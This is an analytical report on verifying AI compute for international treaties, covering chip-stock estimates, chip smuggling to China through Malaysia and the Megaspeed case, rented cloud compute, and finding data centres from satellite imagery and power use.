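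Much of the other 3.36 million also belongs to well-known organisations. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is probably the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100e, that would support about 850,000 H100e, or about a quarter of the category. The figure could be higher, because newer chips do more work per watt, or lower, if some of the capacity is unused. The category also includes national AI projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and government laboratories. "Owner unknown" mostly means that Epoch AI lacked the information to give a company its own figure, and a treaty that required declarations would supply many of the missing figures.

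A chip can be counted as traced without anyone having located it. Epoch AI assigns most Nvidia chips to owners by dividing up Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre sales, and Epoch AI splits that half among companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending. Figures for a single company can differ widely. For 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, while Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 116,000 chips even for a large public company with no evident reason to hide its purchases.

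The ownership data also do not record which country a chip is in. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world total to an owner but has identified the facilities housing only 15%.

The 20.2 million already includes smuggled chips, because Epoch AI starts from manufacturers' sales and a chip has to be sold legally before it can be smuggled. The known cases mostly involve small cloud companies and traders, so most of the smuggled chips are probably in the "other" category. If all of the estimated 660,000 H100e were in that category, they would make up about a fifth of it.

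Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, and they use this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgement about how far tracing could go, not a calculation. The bound would also fail if a traced owner secretly moved chips or if the production total were too low.

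### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

Customs records offer a separate check, since the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares the two countries' records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

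Malaysia had enough chips to supply that amount. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cites a report that the country imported $5.33 billion of graphics processors between February and April 2025, about an eighth of Nvidia's projected revenue for the quarter. Nvidia's accounts don't show where those chips went next, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing address, which may not be where the chips go.

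Converting $3.2 billion into compute requires an assumption about what was in the servers. The table uses prices implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

| Chips in the missing servers | Price per H100e | H100e for $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | $82,000 | 39,000 |
| H100s | $25,000 | 128,000 |
| Mix assumed for Supermicro | $17,700 | 180,000 |
| B200s | $14,800 | 216,000 |

The Supermicro mix is probably the best guess if the servers were smuggled, and gives 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the central smuggling estimate. The H20 row is much lower because Nvidia limited that chip's speed to meet US export rules but still charged a high price for it. H20s were legal to sell to China for most of the period before April 2025. Some of the servers may also have had no AI chips.

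These possibilities would reduce the amount of hidden compute, but they do not explain why Malaysia did not record the exports. The strongest innocent explanation is probably trade through Hong Kong. China normally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination known at the time of shipping. A server made in Malaysia and sold through a Hong Kong dealer would therefore appear in China's statistics as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. China's rule also complicates the smuggling explanation, because China should list a Taiwanese-built server under Taiwan even if it arrives through Malaysia, unless the importer misstates its origin.

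One test is to check whether Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland rose by a similar amount. A match would explain the gap in the statistics but not show that the servers were legal. Not all chips that reach Hong Kong go on to the mainland. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of these companies says it gets the chips from Malaysia.

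Goods that only pass through a Malaysian free trade zone might also be missing from the country's export figures. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 AI servers, worth $12.9 million, that had arrived in the zone by air and were bound for another Asian country, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

Differences in product codes are another possible cause. Two customs offices can honestly classify the same equipment differently, for example as a complete server in one country and as computer parts in the other. But smugglers also use false descriptions. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment whose papers listed the servers as electric components. Finding the missing exports under another code would therefore not show whether anyone had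 broken the law.

Differences in valuation are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these normally add only a few per cent to the price of goods as expensive as AI servers. Smugglers' markups could matter more. If Chinese importers declared resale prices at twice the manufacturer's price, the $3.8 billion would fall to $1.9 billion, still $1.3 billion more than Malaysia recorded. At the Supermicro price, that would be about 73,000 H100e.

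Large gaps are common in trade statistics, even for goods that nobody is smuggling into China. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics finds that China records far more exports to the United States than the United States records as imports, and that this gap grew by $25 billion in a single year. It attributes part of the gap to underreporting on the US side, where tariffs give importers a reason to declare less. In the Malaysian case, the exporter has a reason to hide the trade and the importer does not, since Chinese law does not forbid sales of the chips. Malaysia's records are the lower ones, which fits smuggling, but trade through Hong Kong would produce a gap in the same direction.

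Even if the whole gap came from smuggling, the 180,000 H100e could not simply be added to the total from court cases, because some of the same hardware could appear in both. Megaspeed's data centres, for example, are in Malaysia, and Epoch AI values the company's 50,000 missing chips at about $1.7 billion, just over half of the gap. Trade statistics list values but not serial numbers, so they can't show whether the same chips are being counted twice.

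Export licensing may make more detailed records available. WireScreen reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced licence requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Licence records could be compared with Malaysian import records, although a licence does not show that the shipment happened. The Star's *US Congress releases list of Chinese firms seeking Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips, but these approvals do not show that the chips were shipped either. If all of them reached China and each were as fast as an H100, they would nearly double China's official stock at the end of 2025.

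### What individual shipments and contracts reveal

Some researchers search records for particular chips instead of comparing national totals. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade records and Chinese government contracts. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy 500 to 800 H100e at the prices for H100s and the Supermicro mix.

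That is about a thousandth of the central smuggling estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume because they include only chips that the documents name. The seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments together. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes an earlier search by a different group, which found only six shipments, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. Anyone hiding a large shipment would presumably avoid naming the chips on the customs form, so these searches are likely to find small or careless traders.

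The contracts are similarly limited. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and finds that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the suppliers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia hardware. In one contract, a state-owned research institute bought four A100s from a company not authorised to distribute Nvidia products.

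C4ADS calls these institutions a "key channel" for restricted hardware, but 56 chips would fill only seven standard servers. Some of the chips may not have been smuggled. China bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the controls began, so a reseller offering a few in 2025 could have obtained them from that stock. The contracts can help identify buyers and suppliers to investigate. To estimate a national total from them, researchers would need to know what fraction of purchases appear in public contracts that name the chips, and nobody has measured that fraction.

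### Chips made in China

Customs records don't cover chips that never cross a border. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, to Chinese customers, so any error in the estimate of Huawei's output carries over to the estimate of China's stock. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

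Some chips counted as domestic contain parts made abroad. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, made by TSMC in Taiwan. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In the sales records, the order for these dies would have looked like an ordinary one from a permitted customer.

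Estimates of how many reached Huawei vary widely. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million matching dies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies and has a rated 16-bit speed of about 780 trillion operations per second, or 0.79 H100e. Before any losses in assembly, two million dies would be enough for 790,000 H100e, and three million dies for almost 1.2 million H100e. The difference of about 400,000 H100e is more than a third of China's official stock at the end of 2025.

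Estimates based only on factory capacity could miss the dies from TSMC. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Those dies would be enough for at least five years of production at that rate. Epoch AI's figures, which count chips when they are sold, would also miss a stockpile of unfinished dies.

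Inspectors could cross-check chip output against records of other components. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Inspectors could use memory sales records to set an upper limit on how many Ascend chips Huawei might have finished, but only if they also knew how much memory it had stockpiled. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. The more immediate problem is estimating how many chips the known factories have already made.

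### How a 1% error compares with a treaty limit

A world balance accurate to within 1% could be off by about 202,000 H100e, given the end-2025 stock. The table shows how many clusters of various sizes could fit inside that error.

| Limit | Size in H100e | Clusters within a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest monitored cluster, Scher and colleagues | 16 | about 12,600 |
| Enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 234 | about 860 |
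| Hardware ban, Miotti and colleagues | about 10,000 | about 20 |
| Hardware ban, Aguirre | about 100,000 | about 2 |
| Enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | about 234,000 | fewer than 1 |

If the standard error were 1%, or 202,000 H100e, and inspectors accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 3.29 standard errors, or about 665,000 H100e. This is almost exactly Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI compute smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

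Current estimates also have errors much larger than 1%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's own TPUs implies a standard error of about 11% if the errors are roughly normal.

Inspectors could do much better by checking each site separately, as the IAEA does. With 1,000 declared sites of 20,000 H100e each and a standard error of 1% at every site, each site's balance would be uncertain by 200 H100e. If the errors were independent, many would cancel and the error in the total would be only about 6,300 H100e, because the combined error grows with the square root of the number of sites. If the same mistake affected every site, such as a wrong conversion rate for a common chip, the error in the total would again be 200,000 H100e. Counting serial numbers could reduce the error at each site to nearly zero.

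However, site balances cover only declared chips. To account for undeclared chips, inspectors would still have to compare the declarations with past production, and the margin of error grows with the stock. If the world has 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's projection implies, a 1% error in the opening balance of an agreement starting then would be 400,000 to 600,000 H100e.

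## Compute reached through cloud companies

Trade and production records can help show where a chip is and who bought it, but its user may be in another country. Cloud companies install AI chips in data centres and rent out the computing power over a network. A customer barred from buying the chips can get compute in two ways. A cloud company can send it the hardware, which is diversion and breaks US export rules if controlled chips go to China without a licence. Or the company can keep the hardware where it is and give the customer remote access, which US rules generally allow.

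Unlike diversion, remote access leaves no gap in a company's inventory, so a cloud company could rent all its chips to Chinese customers and still pass a perfect stock check.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, rents chips to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect that it also diverted some. Alice Huang founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Thairath Online reports, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data up to November 2025, that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips. The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

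The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents checked the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

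*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Nvidia's account of the other 50,000 has changed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice), said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

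It is also unclear how completely Nvidia's ban worked. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, in November 2025, five months after the ban. That is about 44,000 H100e if each counts as a B200. Nvidia says the ban is still in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. But Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia said in November 2025 that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia's top lawyer had halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed equipment. Huang could not recall when he learnt of this decision.

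Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. In November 2026 it hired a US law firm to count its Nvidia inventory, according to the Thai news site Post Today (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The department did not say any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. The December charges against Shao, the alleged go-between in the Supermicro case, bring the criminal investigation closer to Megaspeed, but they remain allegations.

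Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 diverted chips in this case still seems reasonable. Nvidia's later statements support the low end and the Shao charges the high end, but neither includes a published count.

### What an audit can settle

An auditor can notice a missing chip only if it is on the auditor's list. Stanciuc reports that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If these are the same 50,000 chips, an auditor relying on Nvidia's figures would have expected about 86,000, found them, and concluded in good faith that nothing was wrong. Customs records exposed the gap because they came from a different source. A treaty register that relied only on owners' declarations would have the same weakness.

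Even with a complete list, an audit shows only what was at a site on the day of the visit. Unless inspectors visit all of a company's sites at once, or seal the equipment they have counted, the company can move servers between sites and have them counted twice. Counting unopened boxes proves very little, and labels can mislead too, as the replicas in the Supermicro case showed. Reuters' *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China* cites a report that five people involved in smuggling said they had got past recent inspections, in some cases with duplicated serial numbers.

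Inspectors who trust their list do not need to count everything to notice a large loss. Suppose 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were gone, and inspectors chose ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips. The chance that all ten would be present is

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 1%.

A small loss is much harder to catch. The 136,000 chips would fill nearly 1,900 racks of 72, and inspectors would have to check 95% of the racks to have a 95% chance of noticing that one particular rack was missing. At the B200's rate, one rack is about 180 H100e, which is not far below the 234 H100e that would exceed the strictest draft treaty's training limit in 100 days.

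Serial numbers are more conclusive when hardware is found where it should not be. The banned rack in Shanghai that Gigabyte traced to a Malaysian customer was discovered through loan documents. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged it as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, and listed its serial number. According to Stan, Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made the rack. A second company had listed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with older restricted chips at the same site, a data centre linked to Alice Huang.

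This is good evidence that the rack went from Malaysia to China, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed sent it. Gigabyte has not named its customer and would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that companies linked to Alice Huang had used as collateral up to $270 million worth of AI equipment, much of it registered at that site. At B200 prices, $270 million buys about 18,000 H100e, a sixth of what Epoch AI attributes to Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Financing records would not include equipment that nobody borrowed against.

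### Aperia and Moonshot AI

Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia. According to Grunewald, its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI values the alleged diversion at $250 million, or about 10,000 H100s. Megaspeed was also a Cloud Partner, so Nvidia's public approval is poor evidence that a company's chips stayed in place.

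The case appears to have grown out of a server-fraud investigation that Singapore made public in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a Singaporean minister's statement that an anonymous tip, not a request from another country, had prompted the investigation. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reports, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, these would hold about 7,300 chips, though it is not certain that they contained Nvidia chips.

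Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, appears in Chinese financing filings as a customer renting servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China. According to the filings, the owner of the servers is a distributor of drones, and the company that sold them to it belongs to an online alcohol retailer. Grunewald notes that Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, Moonshot is a cloud customer, but the servers belong in the estimate of smuggled chips because they are in China. Including them in the estimate of rented compute as well would count them twice. The case suggests that looking for large purchases by AI developers will miss some of their compute, since the buyer on paper may have no connection with AI.

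### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, judged in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. Researchers can estimate smuggling from indictments, sellers and seizures. But renting chips remotely is usually legal, so it produces no court cases, and the contracts are private.

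Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give an idea of how large the rented part would have to be. They put China's official stock at about 1.1 million H100e and smuggled chips at 660,000. If R is the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, the combined share is

(660,000 + R) ÷ (1,100,000 + 660,000 + R).

For this to fall between 45% and 50%, R must be between 240,000 and 440,000 H100e. Rented compute would then make up 12% to 20% of the total, and smuggled chips 30% to 33%. These shares are a reconstruction, not Grunewald's own breakdown, and they may have changed during 2026. Legal imports of Nvidia chips probably haven't changed them much. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, entered mainland China after the US government allowed those sales in December 2025.

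ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million H100e implies much more renting. Subtracting the same official and smuggled figures leaves about 940,000 H100e, at least twice the reconstructed range, and brings the combined share to 59%. Part of the difference could come from ChinaTalk's own assumptions about official and smuggled compute, since an error in either would change the remainder.

The uncertainty about smuggling matters just as much. With R fixed at 440,000, moving from the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling interval to the high end raises the combined share from 40% to 65%. One report, if accurate, would make the high end more likely. According to Grunewald, two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 chips in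 all twelve cases on Epoch AI's list. Nobody has established how many of these 240,000 chips are also among Megaspeed's purchases.

Megaspeed is an example of how much compute one provider can supply. If half of its 136,000 chips were B200s and the rest were H100s, they would equal about 240,000 H100e. Subtracting the 111,000 H100e that Epoch AI assigns to the missing chips leaves nearly 130,000 H100e for the chips that Nvidia found. That is more compute than the company allegedly smuggled, and between 30% and 54% of the reconstructed rental total. The true contribution was probably somewhat lower, since some equipment was still in boxes and some customers may not have been Chinese.

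Rented compute also fluctuates more than a stock of chips does. A company that rents 10,000 H100e for six months uses as much compute as one that rents 5,000 for a year. An estimate for a single date could therefore miss a large training run that ended the month before.

### What a cloud company can see of its customers

Cloud companies hold the best records of rented compute. They know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can measure the data moving between machines. They do not normally look at what a customer is computing, which may be confidential.

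A reporting limit gives customers a reason to split their work. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to have a licence for training runs above 10^22 operations. A developer that wanted to reach 10^24 without one would need at least 100 separate jobs, each of which would occupy only two or three H100s for 100 days. A cloud company that looked at each account separately would see 100 small customers.

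In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) study "compute structuring", which means splitting or altering workloads to avoid regulation. They describe the forms it could take and derive a detection method from realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do. They analyse a range of scenarios in which a developer tries to evade the method, and conclude that it detects these attempts efficiently and is probably practical to implement. They also consider how future changes in AI workloads could defeat the method and how providers might adapt.

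Their optimism is plausible because the parts of a split training run have to be put back together. Jobs that run at the same time must exchange updates, and jobs that run in sequence must pass on a partly trained model. Both leave traces that 100 unrelated customers would not produce. But ordinary customers leave some similar traces, for instance when several teams at one company share data across accounts, so a provider would still have to deal with false alarms.

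This encouraging conclusion depends on honest providers, because the set-up treats the developer as the adversary and relies on the cloud company to detect it. Megaspeed would be poorly suited to that role because its customer Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald. Reporting Alibaba could therefore have put Megaspeed itself at risk. A developer could also spread its jobs over several providers, none of which would see the whole run unless they pooled their records. Sensors inside the data centres could reduce the reliance on what providers report.

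### US rules on remote access

US export rules mainly control where chips go and who owns them. Grunewald explains that renting controlled chips to a Chinese company for use outside China is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Epoch AI adds that providers must still follow restrictions on certain end uses and screen customers against sanctions lists. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia sees such rentals as a way to maintain US leadership in AI, while some politicians and security officials call them a loophole.

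Liability under these rules can depend on what a company knew. A letter to Nvidia from the Senate Banking Committee quotes guidance that a company which proceeds despite unresolved warning signs risks being treated as having had "knowledge" of a violation, and that deliberately ignoring such signs can count against it. This discourages wilful ignorance, but it does not require cloud companies to report every large customer, so it produces no data for estimating rented compute.

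The Megaspeed scandal has led to tighter controls on shipments. The licence requirements of November 2026 apply to chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, and Megaspeed's suppliers now need licences that the Commerce Department will deny by default. Neither step is a general ban on renting out chips already in those countries. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, according to IANS, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers had remotely used advanced US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

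Some suppliers set stricter rules than the law requires. According to TechSpot, Gigabyte forbids its customers to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities, but it relies mostly on their written assurances.

### Who would answer for rented compute under a treaty

A treaty that limited each country's compute would need a rule for how to count chips that sit in one country, belong to a company in a second and serve a customer in a third. In Megaspeed's case, the host would be Malaysia or Indonesia, the owner Singaporean and the users largely Chinese. China's official total would include the nearly 130,000 H100e that Nvidia found, and rise by about 12%, only if the rule assigned chips to the users' country.

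Counting chips toward the country they are in is the easiest rule to check, since the host can send inspectors into the building and shut off the power. The draft by Scher and colleagues largely takes this approach, because it asks parties to find and register the clusters under their control. But a country could stay within its hardware limit while its companies rented as much compute as they liked elsewhere.

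US export law already uses ownership as a basis for rules, but companies can change ownership on paper without moving any chips. According to Kondi, Megaspeed's ultimate owners form a "web" and may have ties to China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the companies blacklisted alongside Megaspeed, as an Alibaba subsidiary. Inspectors would have to settle ownership questions like these before they could add up any owner's compute.

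A limit on training is meant to restrain the user of the chips. But users can change from hour to hour, so counting chips toward the user's country would make national totals unstable. It would probably work better to count chips and operations separately, with the host country answering for the number of chips and the user's country for the operations performed on them. Cloud companies would have to keep the records that connect the two.

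Countries would then have to share those records. Suppose a developer rents 100 H100e in each of three countries for 100 days at half speed. Each host would record about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, below a ban that starts at 10^24, but the total would be 1.3 × 10^24. The draft treaty would count the 300 H100e as a single cluster because they share a workload, but somebody would first have to notice the connection.

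The arrangement would be weakest where the host country had not joined the agreement. Nobody there would have to report the chips or the operations, so the only declaration would come from the user's own government, which in a covert project would be the one cheating. The other parties would have to find the data centre themselves and then work out who was using it.

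## Finding undeclared data centres from images and power use

Heat is the main sign of a data centre. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the site has to release outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e produce about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, and removing that much takes equipment large enough to see in satellite images.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

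Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute finds and measures AI sites, lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form a row alongside it. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid.

These features vary from place to place. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group, notes that some operators in hot, dry countries put their substations indoors, and that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. Most of the features are visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the small fans on an air-cooled chiller are visible only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. Free images from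 the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, which is enough to spot cleared land and new buildings.

A data centre is easier to spot while it is being built than once it is running. Planning and construction typically take 18 to 30 months, and satellites can photograph the land clearing, foundations, steel frame and roof. The foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Once the building is finished, little changes outside except the parked cars. Inspectors could use archived images, which are easier to get than new ones, to study the construction of a building finished before an agreement began.

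Thermal images can show whether a completed site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips run constantly. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal satellite image showing working cooling systems and substations at a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. However, the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and heat alone does not distinguish bitcoin mining from AI computation.

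Electricity records also can't reliably distinguish data centres from some other industrial sites. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, but smelters, paper mills and refrigerated warehouses also run around the clock. Inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, and a government running a covert project would presumably not allow it.

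### Epoch AI's catalogue of known sites

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public list of large AI data centres. At its launch in November 2025, it had 13 sites, all in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that these sites held 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) delivered by then, or about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten still used that 15% in July 2026, but it is now well out of date. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

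The list now has 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, meaning power for the computing equipment. The largest by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100e. The four largest sites average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt. If that rate held for the whole list, the 96 sites would contain about 16 million H100e. Given the coverage interval, sites not on the list would then hold between 4 million and 38 million H100e. Subtracting the list's total from the world total therefore would not reveal a hidden cluster.

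Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news, permits or social media, and only then turns to satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident while looking for others nearby. This approach works well for companies that announce their plans and apply for permits. Its results are much weaker evidence of how many sites a government could hide, so the 46% should not be read as a detection probability.

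After locating a site, Epoch AI estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, and a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. Agreement this close is unusual, and Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

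Misidentifying equipment can cause far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are a more serious problem for searches from above. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. A large site can therefore lack the most useful visual clue even when nobody is trying to hide it, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

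### Checking a known site and searching for an unknown one

The FAS study tested what images add once analysts know where to look. One of its two cases was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

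The other case was xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, more than twice the 15 that the permits covered. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The FAS study also estimated the capacity of a new substation by comparing its size with that of a substation of known capacity. The estimate was within a few megawatts of the local utility's figure.

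These are good results for a treaty that requires declarations, since inspectors could use the same methods to check whether a registered site was growing faster than its owner reported. They are much weaker evidence that the methods would work on unregistered sites. FAS limits its study to data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW and considers satellite images poorly suited to finding them without other leads. Before Khazna's announcement, the Ajman site looked like two fenced construction yards with some storage units, next to a housing development.

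### Clymer's classifier and the 10 MW threshold

The estimate that satellites can find sites down to about 10 MW comes from a 2025 project by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in Clymer's sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

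Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this result to cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, so it looks like a small building with the cooling system of a large one. By contrast, a 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

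The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't establish a sharp threshold. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. It missed all four small sites, but at the 95% confidence level its true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as about 53%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the sample contained. If there were 20 and the classifier found them all, it could still, at the same confidence level, miss up to 14% of such sites in a wider search. They also give no false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that the 10,000 H100e figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

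The detection threshold also depends on a site's power rather than its compute. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a site of the same size and heat can hold more H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt in Epoch AI's data, so 10 MW there would support about 12,400 H100e instead of 10,000. As efficiency improves, a treaty limit set in H100e will gradually fall below the smallest amount of compute detectable by satellite, even if image quality stays the same.

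### How visibility falls with size

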